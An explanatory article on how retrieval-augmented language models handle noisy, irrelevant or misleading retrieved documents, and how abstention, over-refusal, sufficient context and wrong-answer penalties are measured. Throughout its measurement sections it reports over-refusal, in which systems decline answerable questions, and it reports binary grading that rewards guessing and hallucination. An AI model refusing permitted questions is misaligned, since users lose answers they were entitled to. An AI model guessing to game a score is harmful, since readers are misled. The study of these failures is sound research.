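# When retrieval-augmented language models reject their context: abstaining from noise and losing useful evidence

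## How a language model answers from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for a question, and a language model then answers with both the question and the documents in its input. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. Language models already held a good deal of factual knowledge at the time, but it was hard to update that knowledge or see where an answer came from, and the models sometimes produced plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. A collection of documents is easier to manage because an operator can read it and replace it when the world changes.

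Some retrieved documents are irrelevant to the question, some are relevant but don't contain the answer, and some are false. A RAG system can ignore a bad document, fall back on what the model learned in training, or decline to answer. These choices prevent some mistakes, but a system that makes them too readily will lose good evidence or withhold answers it could have given.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its trained weights, or parameters, without documents. A closed-book test measures this knowledge by giving the model only the question.

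### From question to answer

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a RAG test built from news stories. One question in the paper is "Who was awarded the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature?", and the answer is Annie Ernaux.

Most of the work happens before anyone asks. The builder of the system cuts a document collection into passages; Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The retriever, the search component, scores each passage $d$ against the question $q$ by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results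 (the dot product):

$$s(q,d)=\vec q\cdot\vec d=\sum_i q_i d_i$$

It keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores, where $k$ is often 5 or 10.

The retrieved passages go into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. In *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), the prompt began with an instruction, followed by the passages and then the question. The instruction told the model to extract the answer from one of the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it. The model then writes its answer token by token, and each token depends on everything in the prompt and on the model's weights. Nothing in this step forces the model to use the passages, or to use them well. In one of the paper's examples, the question was who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo. The prompt included a passage about Solo winning the ship from Lando Calrissian, but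 the model answered "Han Solo".

The 2020 design was a little different. It had the model compute the probability of an answer $y$ to the question $x$ separately for each retrieved passage $z$, and then averaged:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The weight $p(z\mid x)$ came from the dot product, so a passage's similarity score also determined how much it counted toward the answer. Putting all the passages into one prompt removes the explicit weights, so how much each passage counts depends on how the model processes the prompt. The retrieval step has changed less. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) gives the same dot-product score for dense retrieval (retrieval by learned vectors), and *Aligning Dense Retrievers with LLM Utility via Distillation* (2026) calls similarity search the "bedrock" of real-world RAG.

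### Four documents about a prize

Suppose that the retriever returns four passages for the Nobel question, all invented here:

- The Ernaux report is a news story from October 2022 about the Swedish Academy giving that year's prize to Annie Ernaux. It is a gold document, one that contains the evidence for the correct answer.
- The Gurnah report covers the 2021 prize, which went to Abdulrazak Gurnah. It is on the right topic and does not contain the answer.
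- The tennis report describes a match at the 2022 Qatar Open. It is irrelevant.
- The Murakami article is fluent, on topic and false: it names Haruki Murakami as the 2022 winner. It is a misleading document.

The noise ratio is the share of the documents shown to the model that are noise. Here it is 3/4, because every document except the Ernaux report is noise. Terminology varies between papers. Chen and colleagues define noisy documents as relevant ones that lack the answer, like the Gurnah report. Cuconasu and colleagues call such documents "distracting", call documents like the tennis report "random", and reserve "gold" for the one passage that the makers of a dataset paired with the question.

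### What the similarity score misses

The dot product measures how well a passage matches the question in meaning. The Murakami article matches the question at least as well as the Ernaux report does, because both mention the same prize and year in the same sort of sentence. The formula doesn't compare passages with the facts, so a high score is not evidence that a passage is true.

A retriever may score a document highly for reasons other than its usefulness. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of documents that differed in one controlled respect, using 250 questions for each comparison. For "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", one document opened with a sentence naming the French town of Gonesse, and the other opened with a general sentence about Leonessa. The better retrievers tended to score the document with the answer higher.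 But they also gave higher scores to documents that were short, had the key sentence at the start, matched a name exactly or repeated it, and these features often affected the score more than the presence of an answer did. Another test pitted these features against the answer. One document repeated the title of a video game but never named its publisher, while the other named the publisher in the middle of unrelated text about a Nigerian town. Even the best retrievers scored the document with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. This is a worst case, since the researchers built the documents to exploit every weakness at once.

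Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, found a similar gap when newer retrievers searched tables instead of prose. In their opening example, a query asks which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The table with the answer scores 0.88, slightly below the 0.89 for a table covering the wrong periods. Their benchmark has 209 queries, each with one table that answers it and several near-copies that do not. The best retriever ranked a table from the right family first for 67.0% of queries, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%. A question-answering model had an F1 score (overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1) of 0.755 when given the right table, 0.330 with the top five retrieved tables, and 0.014 with no table.

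The near-copies were designed to be hard, but the problem also appeared in a small set of naturally occurring tables. There, one retriever ranked the right family first for 94.8% of queries but the table with the answer first for 14.3%. So documents can be similar to the question without providing sufficient context, meaning enough information for a definite answer.

### Three acts called rejection

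Something downstream of the retriever therefore has to deal with noise, and writers use "rejection" for at least three different ways of doing it.

Discarding means removing or disregarding a document. A filter might delete the Gurnah report before the model reads the prompt, or the model might read the report but not use it. Either way, the system can still answer.

The model can also answer from parametric knowledge despite the documents. If the prompt contains only the Murakami article and the model answers "Annie Ernaux", it has overridden its context without anything leaving the prompt. Lewis and colleagues saw correct answers without a gold document early on: on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their system got 11.8% right among the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. (Parametric knowledge probably deserves most of the credit, though a passage can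 hold clues to an answer without stating it.)

Abstention means declining to answer the question, for example by saying "I don't know". Chen and colleagues call this "negative rejection", and other researchers call it refusal.

A system can reject documents or abstain from answering without doing the other. For example, a filter can discard all four documents and the model can then name Ernaux from memory. Another system can keep all four, detect that they conflict, and abstain. The rejection rate counts only abstentions, so it would be 0% for a system that always did the first and 100% for one that always did the second.

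### Counting the outcomes

*CalibraRL* (2026), a method for training RAG models to abstain, sorts responses into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, and is meant to discourage only the unnecessary abstentions. Identifying those requires knowing whether the system should have answered. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a grid to show both this and the type of response. The grid below does the same for 100 invented questions, 70 of which the system could have answered correctly.

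| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should answer (70) | 56 | 7 | 7 (over-refusal) |
| Should abstain (30) | 4 (lucky) | 8 | 18 (proper abstention) |

"I don't know" is an over-refusal when the prompt contains the Ernaux report and the model can read it, but a proper abstention when the prompt contains only the tennis report and the model never learned the answer. Researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in less obvious cases. Zhou and colleagues ask the model each question many times, while Chen and colleagues' abstention test is based on whether any document contains the answer.

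Zhou and colleagues also have a category for correct answers to "should abstain" questions, like the four here. They assign that label by applying a cutoff to repeated samples of the model's answers, and an answer can change with the wording of the prompt, so the model still answers some of these questions correctly.

All the usual measures follow from the grid:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
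|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | abstentions ÷ all questions = 25/100 | 25% |
| Over-refusal rate | abstentions on "should answer" questions ÷ all such questions = 7/70 | 10% |
| Missed refusal rate | answers to "should abstain" questions ÷ all such questions = 12/30 | 40% |
| Coverage | answered questions ÷ all questions = 75/100 | 75% |
| Selective accuracy | correct answers ÷ answered questions = 60/75 | 80% |

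Coverage is 100% minus the rejection rate. Selective accuracy means little without it, because a system that answers one easy question and abstains on the other 99 scores 100%. Chen and colleagues compute the rejection rate only on questions where every document is noise and count every abstention as a success, so higher is better in their tables. On a mixed set of questions, a higher rate isn't necessarily better, because some abstentions can be mistakes, as seven of the 25 above are.

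### The cost of a wrong answer

To compare systems that answer different numbers of questions, one has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. A simple rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the wrong-answer penalty. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

which is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With λ = 1 an answer pays if it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 3 it needs to be more than 75% likely to be right, and with λ = 9 more than 90%.

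In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write the same rule in terms of a confidence threshold $t$. They set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$ and propose stating both the threshold and the penalty in the question. (Their text lists a penalty of 2 for $t$ = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Ordinary accuracy takes nothing off for wrong answers (λ = 0), so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when retrieval finds nothing convincing. They keep that diagnosis in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

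The choice of λ can determine whether retrieval appears to help or hurt. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used λ = 1 in the automatic grading for *CRAG*, a benchmark of 4,409 factual questions. Closed-book, GPT-4 Turbo (the April 2024 version) answered 33.5% of the test questions correctly and 13.5% wrongly, and left 53.0% unanswered. With text from up to five web pages in the prompt, it answered 35.9% correctly and 28.2% wrongly, and left 35.9% unanswered. Retrieval thus lowered the rejection rate mostly by turning abstentions into wrong answers. It slightly raised accuracy but reduced the benchmark's average score from 0.200 to 0.077. These figures imply that the closed-book model scores higher for any λ above about 0.16, which is a very mild penalty.

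### Two systems with the same rejection rate

A higher rejection rate can make a system better or worse. Suppose two teams each modify the invented system above, which abstained on 25 questions, so that it abstains on 12 more. System A now abstains on all 12 missed refusals (the four lucky answers and the eight wrong ones). System B instead abstains on 12 questions that the original system answered correctly and should have answered.

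| | Original | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 25% | 37% | 37% |
| Correct / wrong answers | 60 / 15 | 56 / 7 | 48 / 15 |
| Over-refusal rate | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| Missed refusal rate | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Selective accuracy | 80% | 89% | 76% |
| Total score, λ = 0 | 60 | 56 | 48 |
| Total score, λ = 1 | 45 | 49 | 33 |
| Total score, λ = 3 | 15 | 35 | 3 |

System A loses four answers that were correct by luck but avoids eight errors, which improves its score whenever λ is above 0.5. System B loses 12 correct answers without avoiding any errors. Both systems score lower for these losses under plain accuracy (λ = 0).

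RAG systems with very different rejection rates can get nearly the same overall score. When Yang and colleagues had people grade commercial RAG products in 2024, ChatGPT Plus left 1.9% of questions unanswered and a Meta system left 21.8%, but their overall scores were 41.5 and 41.4. The Meta system gave fewer good answers but also fewer wrong ones (16.0% against 25.0%), so it would come out ahead if the penalty for a wrong answer were noticeably above 1.

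A rejection rate can also change for reasons unrelated to what a model knows. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters short factual questions without documents, and instructed them to abstain when they were less than 75% likely to be correct. Adding one line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. When Moon did not allow abstaining, the same models answered between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly, so with the added line they must have abstained on many questions that they could have answered correctly.

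## What counts as a correct rejection

The invented grid stipulated which 70 questions the system should have answered. In a real test, researchers have to decide this for each question. Most start with the retrieved text and say the system should answer if the text contains what a reader needs, and abstain otherwise.

### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, turned "holds what a reader needs" into a definition. For a question $Q$ and a context $C$ (the retrieved text),

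$$(Q,C)\text{ is sufficient}\iff\text{some }A'\text{ is a plausible answer to }Q\text{ given the information in }C$$

"Plausible" means that $A'$ could be an answer to this sort of question, so for a question about a birthplace, $A'$ must be a place. Joren and colleagues left the true answer out of the definition because a deployed system doesn't have it and because benchmark reference answers are sometimes wrong.

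The formula is rather loose on its own, and much of its meaning comes from the hard cases given with it. Some questions are multi-hop, so the reader has to combine several facts, and the context must contain every fact needed to connect them. If the context contains only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is insufficient for answering where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

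Ambiguity is harder. For "What sport does Mia play?", suppose the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this as sufficient, since the text tells the two people apart and answers the question for each. But "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille settles it. (That inference takes a little geography, so the definition evidently lets the reader bring common knowledge. It excludes specialised knowledge, and there is no rule for where the line falls.)

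A false answer can be plausible too, so a prompt that contains only the Murakami article has sufficient context, because the article names a winner. Adding the Ernaux report, which is true, makes the context contradictory, and Joren and colleagues say that contradictory information can make a context insufficient. The label describes whether the text settles the question, even if the answer is wrong, so sufficiency alone doesn't justify answering. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, makes this point about prompts that tell a model to abstain when information is lacking, since a misleading document supplies the missing information but gets it wrong.

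The sufficiency label is also binary. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course requires, and whether the student's grades are good enough. The reference material covers only two of these questions, so the context is labeled insufficient, even though the best response answers those two and declines the third.

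### How far to trust the labels

Labelling every context by hand as sufficient or insufficient would take too long, so Joren and colleagues used a language model. To check its labels, they labelled 115 question–context pairs by hand, without looking at reference answers or model responses. They made the set hard by including many insufficient contexts that mentioned the person or thing in the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93.0% of the human labels when given instructions and one worked example, and 87.0% without the example. Searching the context for the reference answer matched 80.9%.

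The rater's 93% accuracy on 115 examples is good, but it still made eight mistakes, split about evenly between the two directions. With a sample this small, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. The mistakes also matter more on some datasets than on others. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers can change over time, the rater called 77.4% of contexts sufficient. If its error rates there matched those in the check, nearly a quarter of the contexts it called insufficient would actually be sufficient. On Musique, a multi-hop dataset where it called 44.6% of contexts sufficient, the figure would be about 5%.

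Other raters' errors are more lopsided. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) wrongly accepted only 6.44% of insufficient contexts on HotpotQA, another multi-hop dataset, but it rejected 31.60% of the sufficient ones. S2G-RAG can search again after a rejection, so a wrong one may only lead to some extra searching. But a system that abstained whenever this judge found the context insufficient would wrongly refuse nearly a third of the questions that had sufficient context.

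A simpler shortcut is to call a context insufficient whenever it lacks a gold document. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this on 858 conversational questions with four retrievers. For a question about why glucose meters pick up glucose and not other sugars, the retriever missed the gold document but found another explaining that the enzyme in the meter reacts only to D-glucose. The shortcut would count a refusal to answer as correct here, even though the context contained the answer. The shortcut becomes less reliable as retrieval improves. With the weakest retriever, 28% of the contexts without a gold document still contained the answer, compared with 72% with the strongest.

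These percentages come from a language-model judge, which might be too generous, but a test of question answering also supports them. Kochergin and Konovalov tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, with three of the retrievers. It correctly answered 62–67% of the questions where the judge had found the answer in a context without a gold document, compared with 23–30% where the judge had found the context insufficient. The opposite mistake also happens. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites Joren and colleagues for the finding that many contexts annotated as gold are insufficient.

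### Does insufficient context mean the model should abstain?

The usual reasoning has three premises:

1. The context is insufficient.
2. If the context is insufficient, the model has no adequate basis for an answer.
3. If the model has no adequate basis, its answer is too likely to be wrong to be worth giving.

It would follow that the model should abstain. The rater's errors bear on premise 1. Premise 2 leaves out parametric knowledge, and the main results from Joren and colleagues show how much that knowledge can matter. Joren and colleagues gave four models from 2024 questions with retrieved text and split the results by the rater's label. The table gives the percentage of all questions in each group that each model answered correctly.

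| | Sufficient: FreshQA / Musique / HotpotQA | Insufficient: FreshQA / Musique / HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 83.4 / 67.5 | 41.2 / 49.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 83.4 / 71.9 | 44.1 / 61.4 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 74.0 / 66.7 | 33.3 / 40.4 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 23.3 / 64.1 | 6.9 / 10.1 / 37.9 |

Joren and colleagues summarise the results with insufficient context as 35–62% correct. This roughly fits the three larger models, but Gemma did much worse on two of the three datasets. Even with sufficient context, the best models got more than a quarter of the HotpotQA questions wrong or declined to answer them.

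Joren and colleagues read through cases where a model answered correctly from insufficient context and found eight kinds, though they don't report how many cases fell into each. The eight kinds fit into three groups.

Some of the answers are correct by luck. A model that guesses has an even chance of being right on a yes/no question or on a question about which of two bands has more members. It can also guess the intended reading of an ambiguous question.

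In other cases the model draws on memory, either for the whole answer or for the part missing from the documents. One question is which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The context lists actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to supply the role. In a similar case, the context describes *Mickey's Safari* as a video game and names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, and the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

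In the remaining cases, the labels may be wrong. The rater or the model grading the answers made a mistake, or the question needed so many steps that the rater called the context insufficient even though the answering model worked it out. One such question required cross-referencing lists of cycling races and their winners by year.

Only the lucky answers support premise 2. Joren and colleagues think most of the 35–62% are answers the model already knew, but they also report that many correct answers remain after they remove the questions the model gets right closed-book.

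The rate is much lower on the 115 human-labelled pairs, where five models answered 8–23% of the insufficient-context questions correctly. These questions were meant to depend on the context, so memory would have helped less. The benchmark figures therefore shouldn't be read as a general rate at which models answer correctly without sufficient context.

Premise 3 depends on the wrong-answer penalty λ. On the hand-labelled pairs with insufficient context, GPT-4o answered 23.1% correctly and 15.4% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Making it abstain on every pair would improve its score only if λ were above 1.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 9.6% correctly and 40.4% wrongly, so the same rule would improve its score for any λ above about 0.24. Abstaining whenever context is insufficient could therefore help one model and hurt another under the same penalty. Joren and colleagues do not recommend this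 rule. Their ideal system answers when the context together with parametric knowledge is enough, and their proposed abstention method combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence.

### Four combinations of memory and documents

If memory counts, there are two things to find out about each question: whether the model knows the answer, and whether the documents contain it. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, a training method, build on an earlier one called Divide-Then-Align that sorted questions in this way. To find out whether the model knows the answer, they ask the question closed-book several times and check whether the share of correct answers exceeds a cutoff. GPT-4o then judges whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the correct answer. These are the responses that they want the model to learn:

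| | Documents contain the answer | Documents are all noise |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows | Answer | Answer from memory |
| Model does not know | Answer from the documents | Abstain |

When the model does not know the answer and the documents are noise, Shin and colleagues treat even the true answer as a response to avoid, because they don't want to encourage lucky guesses. Suppose the prompt contains only the tennis report. They would count "Annie Ernaux" as correct from a model that reliably names her closed-book, but not from one that guessed. The λ rule would give both models a point. Distinguishing between them makes sense if the purpose is training.

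This scheme and sufficient context can classify the same documents differently. Shin and colleagues test the documents against the true answer, so the Murakami article is noise in their table, although Joren and colleagues would call it sufficient. The table also treats a question as answerable only if memory alone or the documents alone can answer it. The *Claudine's Return* question fails both tests if the documents identify the actress and the model remembers the role but doesn't know who starred in the film. Under this scheme, the model should then abstain, even though it can answer by combining its memory with the documents.

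### When the model knows and the documents do not help

Researchers disagree mainly about the top right cell. Shin and colleagues penalise "I don't know" there. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a benchmark built from the Minecraft wiki, similarly counts an abstention as correct only when neither the documents nor the model's memory can supply the answer.

Others require strict grounding, under which every answer must come from the documents. In Setiawan's benchmark, GRAB-RAG, abstention is the only correct behaviour when the gold passages are missing or when the context includes a passage that Setiawan has edited to support a wrong answer. A model that reads the edited passage and still gives the true answer has failed, on the grounds that the benchmark tests detection of unreliable context and not "chance override". This rule made little difference to the scores, since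 only 4.3% of the answers under misleading context were correct. "Chance" is also a reasonable word for these models, which had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and a closed-book accuracy of just 12%. But a model that knows who won the prize and recognises that the Murakami article is mistaken would not be right by chance, and naming Ernaux is arguably the best thing it could do.

The argument for allowing answers from memory is based on expected score. Answering beats abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above λ/(1+λ), whether the answer came from a document or from its weights. If a model is 95% likely to be right from memory and λ is 3, abstaining gives up an expected 0.8 points.

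Strict grounding can also make models decline many answerable questions when retrieval often misses the relevant passage. Thakur and colleagues gave six open-weight models, some in more than one configuration, a single retrieved passage per question. With a prompt that allowed answers only from the passage, the models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that allowed memory, they declined 5–19% of the answerable ones. Much of this gap comes from the setup. Only 46% of the answerable questions came with the passage they were written from, so a model following the strict prompt had to decline many of the others even if it knew the answer. But the choice of rule matters precisely when relevant passages are missing, and allowing memory suits a general-purpose assistant that answers questions about stable facts from an incomplete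 collection.

The argument for strict grounding is that operators and users can better rely on the answers. Mohammadi points to immigration and admissions advice, where a confident figure from the model's memory may be out of date or wrong for the user's case. If the assistant mixes such a figure with sentences from the reference material, the reader can't tell which is which. An operator can correct a document when a visa fee changes, but cannot easily find every old fee in a model's weights. A grounded answer is also easier to audit because anyone can compare it with the documents, whereas testing what a model has memorized takes repeated sampling and a known correct answer. Strict grounding therefore suits services that answer from an official, maintained source, especially where errors could do serious harm.

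Correct rejection was easy to obtain, at least in a small pilot. Mohammadi wrote 30 cases with three-part questions and reference material that usually covered only some of the parts. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and acknowledge any gaps reduced these rates to 0% and 6%, or 2% and 9% with a stronger model as judge. With the instruction, Llama also withheld answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

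Part of the disagreement is about instructions. Setiawan's prompts tell the model to use only the context, so an answer from memory violates the instructions as well as being ungrounded, while Thakur and colleagues' standard prompt allows memory. A model that follows both prompts will abstain in one test and answer in the other, and scoring its responses to one prompt by the other test's rules would make it seem too willing to answer or too willing to abstain. The dispute is more substantive when the operator gives no instructions. Then the test's designer has to decide what a user would want, which may differ between a trivia question and a visa application.

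*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. When the documents are insufficient, the model flags this and may still offer its best answer from memory, with a warning that it could be wrong. Training rewards the model for correctly judging that the evidence is insufficient, but does not score the answer that follows, to avoid encouraging reliance on memory. The reward therefore does not favour correct answers from memory over wrong ones.

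### Declining and then answering anyway

A response like "The documents don't say, but I think it was Annie Ernaux" combines an abstention with an answer. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) calls such responses hedges and counts them separately. In a hedge, the system acknowledges the gap but then offers related information, such as a figure for a different year or region, whereas in a clean refusal it only declines to answer. The paper compares MARO, a system of five language-model agents that answers questions from 245 Korean policy reports, with vanilla RAG, which retrieves passages once and then answers. Of the 100 questions used, 10 were unanswerable from the reports.

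With Qwen3-14B as the underlying model, three runs gave these counts:

| | Unanswerable (10 per run) | Answerable (90 per run) |
|---|---|---|
| MARO | 7–9 hedges, 0 clean refusals | 0–1 hedges, 0 clean refusals |
| Vanilla RAG | 10 clean refusals | 18–19 clean refusals |

A yes/no measure of abstention would misrepresent MARO whichever way it treated hedges. If hedges count as abstentions, MARO abstains on most of the unanswerable questions, though its readers still receive figures that they didn't ask for. If hedges count as answers, MARO never abstains, though it usually warns its readers. The warnings were also well placed, since they hardly ever appeared on answerable questions. (Ten unanswerable questions are very few, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

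Vanilla RAG refused every unanswerable question, but it also refused a fifth of the answerable ones. In about half of those over-refusals, it had retrieved at least one gold passage. Khoeurn and colleagues attribute the over-refusals to its strict refusal instruction, which is probably part of the explanation. But only one over-refused question per run had all of its gold passages in the prompt, so in some of the other cases the model may have been right that its evidence was incomplete.

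Hedges are also difficult to identify. Khoeurn and colleagues used a keyword rule that counts a response containing "cannot be confirmed" as a clean refusal if it is shorter than 400 characters and as a hedge if it is longer. The rule agreed with human reviewers about clean refusals in 67 of 80 cases, compared with 45 of 80 for a language-model judge. Nobody checked how well the rule distinguishes hedges from answers.

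Mohammadi and Zhao et al. would score the same hedge in opposite ways. Mohammadi counts "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as an unsupported claim, even if it is true, because a hedge does not cancel a claim. Zhao et al. want the model to give a warning followed by its best guess. GRAB-RAG avoids the issue by making every response choose between "answer" and "abstain" in a fixed format, which keeps the scoring unambiguous but can't show how often a model would have hedged.

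A refusal can also contain a factual claim. Thakur and colleagues asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, a fact too recent for the documents. Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points, when it actually provides 4. They call this a premise denial and do not count it as a correct abstention, because a model whose sources stop at a certain date can't tell whether something came into existence later. When they rescored the responses with premise denials counted as abstentions, retrieval still increased correct abstention, but their findings about newer models and about models that reason before answering changed.

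## How systems decide whether to use retrieved documents

Researchers can call a rejection right or wrong because they have the correct answer. A running system has only the question, the documents, and whatever its builders can measure inside the model. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of handling noisy retrieval, including four designs from 2023 and 2024 that decide whether to use documents at different points. In Chain-of-Note, the model writes about each document before it answers. In Corrective RAG, a separate evaluator grades the documents. Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval (SKR) decides whether the model needs documents, and DRAGIN decides when to search while the model is writing.

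Chain-of-Note and Corrective RAG assess the retrieved documents, while SKR and DRAGIN mainly assess whether the model needs them. SKR and DRAGIN can therefore skip a useful document because the model seems able to answer without it.

### Writing a note on each document

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, give the model the question $x$ and $k$ documents (five Wikipedia passages in their prompt). The output is a note on each document, followed by the answer $y$:

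$$(x,d_1,\dots,d_k)\;\to\;(y_{d_1},\dots,y_{d_k},\,y)$$

A note contains a summary of a retrieved document and a discussion of whether it is relevant to the question. If a document answers the question, the model answers from it. If a document only supplies useful background, the model combines it with its parametric knowledge. If every document is irrelevant, the model answers from parametric knowledge alone or, if it can't, writes "unknown".

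The verdict is text, with no numerical threshold, and it works only by influencing the text that comes after it. The documents stay in the prompt, so the tennis report is still there after it is labeled irrelevant in a note.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the United States last hosted the Summer Olympics. One retrieved passage described Chicago's bid for the 2016 Games, and a model that didn't write notes answered 2016. The model that wrote notes recorded that the passage didn't mention whether the bid succeeded, found the 1996 Games in another passage, and answered 1996.

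To teach this to a small model, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes and answers for 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, checked a small sample by hand, and trained Llama 2 7B on the results. They also used GPT-4 itself, with instructions alone. Those instructions have no "unknown" option, so the model is supposed to answer even if no passage is relevant. Zhang and colleagues' version of the Chain-of-Note prompt adds a line telling the model to abstain when it lacks information.

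For the Nobel question, the model might note that the Ernaux report names the 2022 winner, the Gurnah report covers the wrong year, and the tennis report is irrelevant. The Murakami article is harder because it answers the question directly, and the model would probably note it as relevant. The notes would still list two different winners before the model answers, which could help it notice the conflict. Yu and colleagues say that notes help resolve contradictions, but their tests provide little evidence of this because the noise was ordinary retrieved passages that didn't contain the answer.

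Writing notes also raised the average time per question from 0.61 to 12.02 seconds. A faster version used notes in only half of its training and then answered without writing any, in 0.61 seconds. It was only slightly less robust to noise, but it leaves no notes for a person to inspect.

### Grading the documents with a separate model

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, take the grading away from the model that answers. (Their method is usually abbreviated to CRAG, but it has no connection with the CRAG benchmark.) The evaluator is a fine-tuned version of T5-large, a language model with 0.77 billion parameters. It reads the question together with one document at a time and gives that document a relevance score $s_i$ between −1 and 1. There are usually ten documents per question, and the verdict depends only on the highest score:

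$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{Correct} & \text{if } \max_i s_i>\tau^+\\[2pt] \text{Incorrect} & \text{if } \max_i s_i<\tau^-\\[2pt] \text{Ambiguous} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

"Correct" means that at least one document looks relevant, not that its contents are true. What happens next depends on the verdict:

- After "Correct", the system cuts the documents into strips of a few sentences and scores each strip with the same evaluator. It drops strips that score below −0.5 and gives the model the best five of the rest.
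- After "Incorrect", it discards all the documents and searches the web. ChatGPT turns the question into keywords, Google returns pages (with Wikipedia preferred), and the evaluator picks out the relevant paragraphs.
- After "Ambiguous", it does both and combines the results.

The language model then answers regardless of the verdict. Corrective RAG has no rule for abstention, so after a negative verdict it uses different documents instead of answering "I don't know".

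Yan and colleagues set the two thresholds separately for different tasks. For PopQA, whose test questions concern obscure people, places and works, $\tau^+$ was 0.59 and $\tau^-$ was −0.99. For writing biographies, they were 0.95 and −0.91. A lower threshold of −0.99 may look almost impossible to fall below, since every document must score close to the minimum. But Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran the same evaluator on 1,385 PopQA questions and got "Incorrect" for nearly a fifth of them, so the scores probably cluster near the ends of the scale. Phi-3-mini, a small model, wrote the answers:

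| Verdict | Share of questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 18.2% | 36.1% |

This run had no web search, so the model answered from memory after "Incorrect". It did better than after "Ambiguous", when it still had documents. That doesn't prove the ambiguous documents did harm, because the two groups contained different questions. For instance, questions about film directors and composers mostly fell into the ambiguous group.

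The evaluator's training taught it to recognise the right subject, which is easier than recognising an answer. Yan and colleagues used passages from the Wikipedia page about the question's subject as positive examples and other retrieved passages as negative ones. Yalavarthi measured how much each word contributed to the score in nine cases and found that matching names contributed most. For "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the word "Henry" raised the score when the document was Feilden's Wikipedia article and lowered it when the document was about mitochondria. Nine cases is a very small sample, but other results are consistent with this finding. On 40 questions about people's religion, the most common verdict was "Correct", yet the model answered only 5.0% correctly. On a set of science questions, which rarely name a person, the verdict was "Ambiguous" 88.3% of the time.

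In the Nobel example, the Ernaux report would probably score above the upper threshold and make the verdict "Correct". The strip filter should then remove the tennis report and perhaps the Gurnah report. It would probably keep the Murakami article, which names the right prize and year, so the model would receive text naming two different winners. If the retriever had missed the Ernaux report, the Murakami article alone could produce the verdict "Correct" and prevent the web search that would have found the real winner. This is a prediction based on how the evaluator works, since neither paper tested misleading documents.

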